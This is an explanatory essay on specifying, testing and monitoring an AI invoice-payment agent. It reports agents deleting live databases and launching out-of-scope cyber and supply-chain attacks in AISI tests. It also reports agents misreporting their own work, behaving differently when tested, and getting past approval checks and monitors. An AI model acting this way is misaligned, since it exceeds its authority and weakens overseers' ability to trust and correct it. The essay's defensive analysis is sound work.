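Combining safety properties gives another safety property, as Alpern and Schneider showed, but combining liveness properties can produce a contradiction. One manager might require that a disputed invoice eventually settle permanently at "paid", and another that it settle permanently at "refused". Each requirement can still be met whatever the invoice's current status, but no run can meet both. Two prohibitions can't conflict in this way, because an agent that does nothing obeys them both.

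Tightening a policy keeps its earlier guarantees but leaves the agent less able to do its work. Schneider notes that a stricter policy may exclude harmless runs, and that the strictest possible policy allows no runs at all.

There is no comparable way to move an agent step by step towards what its operator meant. Suppose one version of the invoice agent pays 20 bills a month that the company doesn't owe and delays 10 that it does. A new version pays only 5 wrong bills but delays 200 correct ones. If a wrong payment costs $400 and a delay costs c dollars, the monthly costs are:

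Old version: 20 × $400 + 10c = $8,000 + 10c

New version: 5 × $400 + 200c = $2,000 + 200c

The new version is better if a delay costs less than about $32, and worse if it costs more. The company has to put a price on delay before it can rank the two versions, and that price probably varies between a large manufacturer and a one-person repair business. Real agents differ in many more than these two respects.

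Adding an instruction doesn't work like adding a limit either. If the company tells the new version to "settle undisputed bills promptly", the agent may delay fewer bills because it treats more of them as undisputed. Wrong payments could then rise again. The company would have to retest the agent, including on cases that the earlier version handled correctly.

### Failures without an attacker

The gap between a written goal and its purpose also causes specification gaming. Such gaming often happens because the goal is a measurement that stands in for something harder to measure. The agent chooses whatever improves the measurement, even when that doesn't help with what the operator wanted.

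The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that disables security updates to maximise uptime. If updates require one ten-minute restart in a 30-day month, disabling them raises uptime from about 99.98% to 100%. The uptime figure reflects the ten lost minutes but not the attacks that the updates would have prevented.

The operator could forbid the agent from disabling updates. The agent might then put off each update until the next day, every day. It would never have disabled anything, and its uptime would still be 100%. The operator wants the machine to install every update eventually, which is a liveness property.

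The agencies separate specification gaming from two related failures. In over-optimisation, an agent pursues its goal to an extreme because nobody has set clear boundaries. An invoice agent told to reduce late payments might pay every bill on the day it arrives and leave too little in the bank for wages. In the other failure, the agent misreads an ambiguous instruction. An agent told to hold "Acme's invoices" during a dispute might hold those of a different company with a similar name. A payment cap wouldn't prevent that mistake, since the agent hasn't paid anyone.

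In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his project's live database during a code freeze, despite a fairly clear instruction to make no changes without permission. The instruction was text for the model to read and did not change the agent's permissions, which still allowed it to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

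That separation is a good limit, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, however it interprets an instruction. But the separation doesn't make the agent respect a freeze. The agent could still rewrite the project's code while its user believed that nothing was changing.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing their evaluation tasks, with no outside attacker directing them, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

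### Limits can be hard too

Checking a limit can be very hard once permissions can change, so the contrast between limits and intentions is easy to overstate. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a system's permissions as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might access, and each cell lists its rights to that thing. Commands can add or remove rights, or create new rows and columns, if the table already contains certain other rights. Harrison and colleagues asked whether any sequence of commands could give a particular right to someone who shouldn't have it.

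They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system, though it can be answered for many particular systems. If nobody can change the table, for instance, reading it is enough. They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admitted that such systems aren't very realistic. An operator can keep the question manageable by preventing agents from granting rights or creating other agents.

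Permissions that look harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses this danger. Suppose the company's purchasing agent can create orders and mark goods as received, and the invoice agent can pay any invoice that matches those records. Together they can pay for imaginary goods, which neither could do alone. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence one another through shared records or messages, then checking what each connected group could do. The method deliberately flags connections that may never cause harm, and Parisel illustrates it with a worked example but does not test it in a real company.

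Rules about information are harder still. Suppose the company wants no supplier to be able to learn a rival's prices from the way the agent pays it. To check this, someone has to compare what the supplier saw in one run with what it would have seen if the rival's prices had been different. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies such requirements, which apply to a system's whole set of possible runs rather than to each run separately.

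A monitor that sees only the current run can't enforce this kind of rule exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the same result, such as never letting data labelled as a price reach a payment reference. This is one reason information-flow systems block some harmless actions.

The argument for tightening also fails for these requirements. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Someone who sees a 1 can't tell whether it is the secret, because the system could have produced it anyway. If a new restriction leaves the secret bit as the only permitted output, the system has fewer possible outputs than before but reveals the secret every time.

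The invoice company's daily cap could do this in a small way. Suppose that before the cap, the agent chose whether to pay each bill that day or the next without regard to other suppliers. With the cap, it has to wait whenever other suppliers' bills have used up the day's allowance. A supplier that notices more delays could infer that other suppliers are billing more. The leak is minor, and the cap is still worth having, but the company can't assume that every new limit preserves confidentiality.

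### When the intention is nearly written down

An operator can write down almost everything it wants from a narrow task. "Pay the landlord $2,000 on the first of each month, to this account" fixes the amount, the recipient and the deadline. It leaves out unusual events, such as the landlord selling the building, but a person can handle those. An ordinary scheduled payment can do this job without AI. The joint guidance lists the ability to carry out underspecified objectives as one of the differences between agents and earlier systems, so companies tend to need agents most for tasks they can't fully describe.

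The invoice agent falls in between. It needs a model to read bills from 800 suppliers in different formats, but ordinary software can compare the results with the company's records. Of 2,000 invoices a month, the written test produces 20 false matches and 60 false mismatches, so it is right for 1,920, or 96%. The company could reasonably call that close to what it meant. The false mismatches go to a clerk, but the false matches go through without anyone looking at them.

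Defenders of limits can reply that a cap such as the $60,000 daily one contains the damage whatever the agent was trying to do. This is a strong reply for large, sudden losses, and a good reason to set limits before trying to perfect the agent's judgment.

The daily cap is less effective against small losses that continue. The 20 wrong payments a month average one per working day, or $400 against a $60,000 cap. They would cost $96,000 in a year without the daily total ever coming near the cap. The cap also does not prevent harm from payments the agent fails to make. If one of the 60 held invoices is from the only supplier of an essential part, and that supplier stops delivering, the company could lose far more than the amount of the bill. Lowering the cap would only make late payments more likely.

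## Specifying the task and testing whether the agent keeps to it

No monitor can check whether the company owes a bill, so the company depends on the agent to choose well among the payments its limits allow. The company can improve those choices by writing better instructions, and it can test how the agent acts on them.

### Rewriting a vague order

Suppose the invented company's payment system was down for three working days, and 300 invoices are waiting on Monday. The accounts manager tells the agent to "clear the backlog by Friday". A clerk would know what she meant, but the agent could follow her words by paying all 300 invoices, rejecting them all or moving them to an archive folder.

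Paying them all by Friday is also impossible. At $400 each, the backlog comes to $120,000. New invoices use $40,000 of the $60,000 daily cap, which leaves $20,000 a day, enough for 50 old invoices. The agent could pay at most 250 of the 300 by Friday evening. The manager has given it a goal that conflicts with a limit, and hasn't told it which takes priority.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to set constrained objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules, and to have agents stop and ask a person when a case is uncertain. A better order might look like this.

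| Part | What the manager writes | What ordinary software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay suppliers what we owe them and nothing else. An empty queue is not the goal. | Nothing |
| Scope | Work only on the 300 listed invoices. You may read orders and delivery records and request payments. Anything not listed here is out of scope. | The invoice numbers and the tools the agent uses |
| Deadline | By 5 p.m. on Friday, give every invoice one status: paid, scheduled for next week, or with a clerk. | That each invoice has a status, and that the bank confirms the payments |
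| Priority | Pay the earliest due dates first. Never exceed the cap to meet the deadline. | Due dates and the cap |
| Unclear cases | Don't pay if the order or delivery record differs, if the bill may be a duplicate, or if you are unsure. Send the clerk a question. | Differences and exact duplicates, but not whether the agent is unsure |
| Stopping | Stop if the payment tool fails twice or if you have sent 60 invoices to clerks. | Both conditions |
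| Report | List what you didn't finish, and why. | The list against the payment records |

The company should enforce as much of the third column as it can in software, so that those rules apply even if the model doesn't follow them. It can also find misunderstandings early by asking the agent what it would do with ten sample invoices before giving it access to the payment tool.

The new order still has gaps. At the rate assumed earlier, about three of the 300 invoices will probably match their records even though the company doesn't owe them, so the agent could follow every line of the order and still pay out $1,200 by mistake. Paying by due date could leave the supplier of an essential part until last. The instruction to ask when unsure works only if the agent recognises that it is unsure. The agencies point out that developers typically train language models to produce answers people rate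 highly, rather than to notice when a question is beyond their knowledge.

One of the new rules creates another way for the agent to go wrong. The job stops when the agent sends a 60th doubtful invoice to clerks, so an agent that puts finishing first could pay that invoice instead. The manager can prevent this by having software count the mismatches directly, but only if she thinks of the problem first.

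### What developers reward in training

Some of this work happens before the company buys the model, when developers train it to rank instructions by source. The developer's own rules usually come first, then the operator's standing instructions, then users' requests. Text that arrives through a tool, such as an invoice, has no authority of its own. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, and the model gets a better score for following the higher-ranked source.

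If the standing instructions tell the agent to hold disputed bills and a clerk asks it to pay everything, then under the ranking the agent should hold the disputed bills. Following the ranking is a learned tendency, so hostile text can still defeat it. The ranking also doesn't help with the backlog order, which came from the right person but was vague.

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many practice tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program, or a reward model (a second model trained to predict people's ratings). To teach an agent to stay in scope, developers can build tasks where the quickest route requires something the agent is not permitted to use, then give the agent a higher score for stopping or asking than for taking that route.

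The difficulty is that training rewards whatever the grader measures. Imagine that a developer gives the agent one point for each invoice it pays and none for an invoice it sends to a clerk. Paying everything gets the highest score. So the developer subtracts a penalty P for each wrong payment the grader detects. If q is the chance that the company doesn't owe a particular bill, and d is the share of wrong payments the grader detects, the average score for paying it is:

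1 − q × d × P

Training therefore favours paying whenever q is below 1/(d × P). With a penalty of 10 and a perfect grader, it favours paying any bill with less than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the grader detects only a quarter of wrong payments, that threshold rises to 40%, and training rewards the agent for paying bills it should clearly question. If the grader never detects some kind of wrong payment, increasing the penalty won't discourage the agent from making it.

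Raising the penalty also makes the agent less useful. At a penalty of 100, with a perfect grader, the agent does better by sending a clerk any invoice with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. Clerks would then have to check far more genuine invoices.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend including security constraints in the reward alongside performance goals, and testing for specification gaming. They also suggest training agents in simulated environments, where bad actions harm nobody. These steps are sensible, but an agent trained in simulation learns to follow only the rules that its grader checks.

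Gaming is common in the tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities, though this doesn't mean that models cheated in most runs.

### Tests for out-of-scope actions

Later that month, in one of its own tests, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions. OpenAI counts 19 events, two of them involving its GPT-5.6 Sol.

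OpenAI says the agents' prompt identified the networks that were in scope and named several systems that weren't. AISI had enabled live internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous cyber activity. Better isolation would have prevented the harm, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents tried to do.

AISI then built a test around this kind of failure and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe how it worked:

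1. A language model wrote 100 scenarios. Each gave the agent a hard cybersecurity challenge and a list of networks in scope. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident.
2. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed.
3. Another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated everything the agent's tools would reach, so nothing the agent did could affect a real system.
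4. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns.
5. Language models graded the runs, and people reviewed the grading.

The researchers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which someone plants malicious code in software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra reached the last stage of such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

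The 29.2% counts runs in which Astra tried to deliver malicious code to a project outside the test. Help Net Security describes these as completed attacks, but in some of them the project's simulated maintainer refused the code. Other runs ended before Astra got as far as trying to deliver it, so a longer test might have produced a higher figure.

There are also good reasons not to read 29.2% as a rate for ordinary use. The researchers designed the scenarios to draw out this behaviour. They also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). They expect the classifiers would have blocked much of it.

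For an operator, the most useful result is that adding one sentence greatly reduced how often Astra acted against outside targets. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," it did so in 4 of 49. The rewritten backlog order includes a similar sentence for this reason.

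But 4 in 49 is still about 8%, and clearer wording probably can't remove all of it, because Astra often reasoned about the scope of the test and sometimes attacked a target that it had already classified as out of scope. The reasons it gave included that the attack was designed to be harmless and that no other route was left.

Asking for permission didn't solve the problem either. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked about a specific action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the test software sent its standard message telling the agent to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated that message as permission, sometimes after noting that it was probably automated. The two older models never asked, but they attacked less often.

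Automatic messages like this are standard in software that runs agents unattended, so the invoice company should check whether its scaffolding sends them. If the agent asks whether to pay invoice 4417, the payment software should hold it until a named clerk answers about that specific invoice. The software should treat silence, or a general instruction to carry on, as a no.

Souly and colleagues consider simulation awareness the main weakness of their results. Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were fake and acted differently because of them. They think this may have caused some of the attacks, since an agent that concludes nothing is real has less reason to hold back. They still find the behaviour concerning, and the July incident supports their concern because the agents involved acted against real targets.

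OpenAI's test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra had stopped exceeding its scope. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

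### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its results, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also described its actions less accurately than its predecessor did.

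Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. But it had become better at avoiding stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within the scope of its task while still letting it work through obstacles.

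The penalty in the invoice example involved the same trade-off, because one number determined both how often the agent overreached and how often it gave up. OpenAI hasn't said that this trade-off caused the problem, and it planned to investigate. It also intended to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

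OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. That conclusion may be too strong, but a score is weaker evidence of alignment when the model recognises tests more often.

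Given the finding about reports, the invoice company shouldn't accept the agent's own summary as proof that the backlog is clear. The payment records will show which invoices the agent paid, and the queue will show which ones it skipped.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the company tests its agent on n invoices and sees no wrong payments. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is:

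(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a test with no failures would have been less than 5%. The company pays about 24,000 invoices a year, so multiplying that number by the bound gives the corresponding upper bound on wrong payments per year.

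| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong payments a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 24 |
| 24,000 | 0.0125% | 3 |
| 72,000 | About 0.004% | 1 |

To show that the agent makes fewer than one wrong payment a year on average, the company needs about 72,000 error-free runs. Even then it couldn't promise a year without errors, because at a rate of one error per 24,000 invoices, the chance of at least one in a year is about 63%.

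If the agent fails once during the test, the company needs about 114,000 runs, because the bound rises to roughly 4.7/n. The company also has to know the right answer for every invoice it tests. Checking 72,000 invoices at two minutes each would take one person 60 working weeks. If the checker recognises only one wrong payment in five, the bound becomes 15/n, and a test with no recorded failures needs 360,000 runs. The 50,000 past decisions don't help much, because the model learned from them and may do better on them than on new invoices.

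Testing is much better at finding common failures. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, 300 runs have about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Checking a few hundred invoices carefully is therefore well worth the effort, even though it proves little about rare errors.

### When the bound fails

The arithmetic depends on the runs being independent. AISI found 4 failures in 49 runs, but those runs covered only ten scenarios, and runs of the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. Even if all 49 had been independent, the true failure rate could have been from about 2% to 20%.

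The invoice company has the same problem with its 800 suppliers. In the extreme case, the agent handles either all of a supplier's invoices correctly or all of them wrongly. The 72,000 clean runs then amount to only 800 independent tests, and the bound rises from one wrong payment a year to 90.

The bound also holds only if future conditions resemble the test. A new model version, a new invoice format or an extra tool can change how the agent behaves, so strictly the count of error-free invoices should restart from zero after each such change. At 2,000 invoices a month, the company would need three years without an error or an important change to reach 72,000. If the vendor updates the model every quarter, each version handles only 6,000 invoices, and the bound never gets below 12 wrong payments a year.

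An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption. Suppose one invoice in 100,000 happens to contain wording that gets the agent to pay a false claim. A test of 72,000 random invoices has about a 49% chance of missing it. A fraudster who discovers the wording can put it in every invoice they submit, and the agent will fail on all of them. The 3/n bound applies only to the average failure rate on ordinary invoices, so it can't replace a test by someone who is trying to beat the agent's rules.

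Finally, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. If the agent detects tests and behaves differently in them, more runs give a more precise estimate only of its behaviour in tests. No formula corrects for this, because the company doesn't know how much the agent's behaviour differs outside them.

The company can learn more from its tests by using real invoices and the software it normally uses. The agencies suggest varying the tools available, the level of autonomy, the timing and whether other agents are present. They also note that an agent may act differently when given the same prompt twice, so the company should run important cases several times. AISI's results are a reason to include some jobs that the agent can't finish without breaking its rules, such as the original backlog order, to see whether it stops.

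### Choosing where to put the effort

A company with limited time can narrow the agent's task, improve its instructions, test it more, or increase its autonomy more slowly. For the invoice agent, narrowing the task should come first, because it reduces the possible harm even if the model misreads its instructions or behaves differently in tests than in real use. The company could restrict the agent to suppliers with a year of payment history and invoices that match their orders exactly. If that covered 1,400 of the 2,000 invoices a month, clerks would handle the other 600, which would take 30 hours at three minutes each.

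Narrowing a task can be less effective than it looks. Parisel points out that an agent without access to something may still have the authority to approve someone else's access. If the company takes away the invoice agent's payment tool but another program automatically pays whatever the agent marks "approved", the agent has lost very little power.

Better instructions take the least effort. The manager can write the backlog order in an hour, and AISI's extra sentence shows how much a clear boundary can help. But the remaining 8% is a reason not to rely on them. Instructions work only if the model follows them, so they are better suited to matters of judgment, such as which doubtful bills to ask about, than to rules that software could enforce.

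More testing is worthwhile up to a point. The first 300 runs can reveal a failure rate of 1%, but after 3,000 runs, lowering the bound from 24 wrong payments a year to one takes another 69,000. That effort would usually be better used trying to defeat the agent or testing new kinds of difficult case.

Increasing autonomy slowly helps with failures that nobody thought to test for, because the agent meets real conditions while it can still do little damage. The agencies recommend a phased approach in which operators use continuous evaluation to decide when to extend an agent's access and when to take it back. For the invoice agent, the phases might be:

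1. For six weeks, or about 3,000 invoices, the agent recommends payments and clerks make them.
2. The agent pays invoices of up to $500 from established suppliers, and clerks handle the rest.
3. The agent pays invoices of up to $5,000 from any supplier in the register.

The company should decide in advance how many errors would keep the agent from moving to the next phase, since a manager with a backlog will be tempted to relax the standard. The agent must not be able to move itself to the next phase. If it takes any out-of-scope action, even a harmless one, the company should return it to the previous phase.

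This approach is slow, and a good record in one phase is only partial evidence of how the agent will behave in the next. In the first phase the agent has no payment tool, so its record can show that it judges invoices well, but not what it does when it can move money. Model updates add to the delay. If the vendor replaced the model every 13 weeks and the company repeated the six-week phase each time, clerks would be making all the payments for nearly half the year. The company could shorten that time by running each new version on the last 3,000 invoices with the payment tool disconnected, but it would then be relying more heavily on a test.

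## Checking decisions before and after they take effect

Even after careful testing and a slow rollout, the invoice agent will get some payments wrong, so the company has to check the agent's decisions in daily use. Suppose a supplier bills the company $2,400 for 60 air filters at $40 each. The purchase order and the delivery record both show 60 filters. But 20 of them arrived cracked, and the warehouse agreed by phone to send them back, so the company owes only $1,600. Nobody has entered the return yet, so the agent proposes to pay the full $2,400.

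| Stage | What someone can check | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Whether the amount, account and order match the company's records | Payment software |
| Approval | Whether the company owes the money, including facts missing from the records | A clerk who can ask the warehouse |
| Execution | Whether the bank sent exactly the approved amount, and only once | Payment software, then the financial controller |
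| Use by other systems | Whether they take "paid" to mean more than that money left the account | The managers of those systems |
| Correction | Whether the $800 came back and every record that relied on the payment is now right | Head of accounts |

The payment software would approve this invoice because all the records agree. Only someone who talks to the warehouse is likely to stop the payment before it goes out.

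### Which decisions need a person

Checking all 2,000 invoices at three minutes each would take clerks 100 hours a month and cancel much of the benefit of having an agent. The company therefore has to choose which payments a person checks, and the best candidates are those that are large, unusual or hard to reverse.

An irreversible action deserves a person's attention even when it looks routine. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, deleted the company's production database and its backups in response to mismatched credentials, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

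Some payments are harder to reverse than others. A supplier that bills the company every month will usually credit an overpayment against the next invoice, but a fraudster who has already emptied the account won't return the money. The first payment to any new or changed account should therefore need a clerk's approval, even if it is only $50. The company could also require approval for any payment over $2,000. Software could compare each invoice with the same supplier's past bills and refer any that is more than three times the normal amount to the clerk.

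If these rules select 100 invoices a month, clerks could spend 15 minutes on each and use only 25 hours in total. Fifteen minutes is enough time to phone the warehouse about the filters.

### Why people approve by habit

The best figures on how people handle approval requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its users approve 97% of permission requests, according to the Anthropic post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

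A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor swapped the text of one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

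The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic replacement for these requests. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, and it should concern any company whose clerks approve dozens of payments in a row.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan probably gets more attention because it describes a whole piece of work and gives the user something to disagree with.

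The invoice company can apply this to its approval screen by replacing "Pay $2,400?", which a clerk can answer without thinking, with "How many of the 60 filters did the warehouse accept?", which the clerk has to look up. The company can also repeat Anthropic's experiment by slipping 20 false invoices into the clerks' queue, with software that never pays them. If the clerks catch only three, their approval adds little protection.

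### Adding a second model

Anthropic's replacement for most permission requests is called auto mode, and it combines fixed rules with a second model:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project's own folder.
2. For other actions, a second model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment. Anthropic tuned this stage to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick judgment is to block, the model examines the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
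4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking a person.

The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the outside material the agent has read. As a result, a hostile web page or a persuasive explanation from the agent can't influence the second model directly.

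In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The inattentive testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%.

Auto mode did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A similar model checking payments might treat a clerk's approval of last month's filter invoice as approval of this one.

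The miss rate also depends heavily on the type of request. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

| Check | What it does well | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Exact comparisons, made the same way every time | Anything the records don't show |
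| Second model | Odd amounts, wording or patterns that nobody wrote a rule for | Actions it wrongly thinks someone approved, and text written to fool it |
| Clerk | Facts outside the system, such as a phone call about cracked filters | Errors that follow a long run of correct requests |

The invoice company could apply the fixed rules to every payment and have a second model check those that pass. Clerks would see the payments the model flags and any that are large, unusual or hard to reverse. The filter invoice would reach a clerk because it is above $2,000. The second model would probably let it through, since the return isn't in any of the records it could read.

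It also helps if the second model is from a different family than the agent's, because related models may make the same mistakes. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the US agencies' October 2026 practices for AI incidents recommend using several monitoring models, ideally from different families.

### Counting false alarms

As with the backdoor detectors, most of a payment monitor's alarms can be false, because wrong payments are rare. Suppose better instructions have halved the agent's 20 wrong payments a month to 10. The monitor catches 90% of wrong payments and flags 5% of good ones. Each month it raises:

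Real alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alarms: 1,990 × 0.05 = 99.5

That makes about 108 alarms, of which 9 are real. At three minutes each, a clerk could check them all in about five and a half hours, which is manageable. The bigger problem is that a clerk who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 11 times out of 12. If the clerk recognised only half the real ones, the company would stop four or five of its 10 wrong payments. If the clerk recognised 13.6%, the rate Anthropic's testers managed, it would stop about one.

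The next table applies the error rates of auto mode's two stages to the same 2,000 payments. Those rates come from coding, and a monitor for invoices could do much better or worse. They still show what a company gains and loses by reducing false alarms.

| Monitor | Wrong payments caught | Good payments flagged | Alarms a month | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 5% | 108 | 8% |
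| Auto mode's quick judgment alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 178 | 5% |
| Auto mode with both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 16 | 51% |

Using both stages instead of the quick judgment alone lets through about one more wrong payment a month but removes about 161 false alarms. That is probably a good trade if the clerk then takes each alarm seriously. For a payment of $50,000, the company might prefer the more cautious setting.

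As the agent improves, each alarm is less likely to be correct. If the agent made only one wrong payment a month, the 90% monitor would still raise about 101 alarms, almost all of them false. The company should then retune the monitor, or clerks will learn to ignore it just as errors become harder to find.

### Sending the payment once

Suppose a clerk approves a $2,400 invoice for filters and an AI agent requests the payment. If the bank's reply is slow, the agent may treat the payment as failed and request it again. To prevent a double payment, the payment software can give each invoice a unique payment number, and the payment service can refuse any number it has already processed.

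The next morning, the financial controller compares the bank statement with the list of approvals. This check is independent because the bank writes the statement and the agent can't alter it. The comparison will reveal a payment that nobody approved or one that went out twice, but not the $800 overpayment, because the bank sent exactly what the clerk approved.

### How one error becomes several

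The company's ledger now shows the filter invoice as paid in full. The purchasing agent infers that the warehouse accepted all 60 filters, so it counts 60 usable ones in stock and postpones the next order. Three weeks later the factory runs out of filters, which could cost the company far more than $800.

People checking the stock figure might also mistake repetition for confirmation. The ledger, the stock system and a monthly report may all show 60 good filters, but the stock system copied the ledger and the report copied the stock system, so all three contain the same mistake.

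When one Claude Code agent delegates work to another, the second receives the first agent's instruction in the place where a user's message would normally appear. A check of the second agent alone would treat the task as authorised by the user, even if the first agent had made it up. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it. It checks again when the results come back, because the second agent may have read hostile material while working.

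The invoice company can limit the spread of an error by keeping "payment sent", "goods received" and "goods accepted" as separate fields. Only the system or person with first-hand information should fill in each one. The purchasing agent would look for "goods accepted", find it blank and ask the warehouse. Each field should show its source and time so that staff can later trace what relied on it.

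### What a decision record must hold

When the shortage comes to light, the head of accounts has to find out why the company paid for 60 good filters. For each payment, she needs a record of:

- the invoice exactly as the agent received it, and the order and delivery records as they stood at that moment
- the versions of the model, instructions and payment rules in use
- the identity of the agent and of anyone it was acting for
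- every action the agent requested, including those the software refused
- the result of each check, who approved the payment and what that person saw on the screen
- the bank's confirmation and any later correction.

The words "as they stood at that moment" matter because someone may enter the return a day later. A record that only linked to the current delivery data would then make it look as if the agent had ignored the return. The approval screen matters too, because if it had no space for returned goods, disciplining the clerk won't prevent the next overpayment.

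A series of refused requests can reveal an attack, even though none of them had any effect. According to the National Law Review, the October practices call for keeping records of rejected actions, along with tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did.

The record can include the agent's own explanation, but only as a lead to follow up. An explanation such as "Paid because all goods arrived" is text the model produced, and it may not describe what determined the payment. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security firm Mitiga likewise advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence.

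For the same reason, the agent must not be able to write to its own log, even when no attacker is involved. An agent told to tidy up failed transactions might delete the entries that show what went wrong.

The payment software should instead write the log to a separate server that the agent can't reach. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Someone who controlled the server could recalculate every hash, but the company can guard against this by sending the latest hash to its outside auditor each day.

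### When the right answer arrives late

Good records show what the agent did, but not which payments were wrong. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, identifies this gap and many others from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The report collects practitioners' views and doesn't measure how common each problem is.

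Practitioners said that they lack trusted standards for monitoring AI systems in use, and that distributed systems scatter logs across many places. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. The correct answers needed to judge a system's output often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. One participant said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear.

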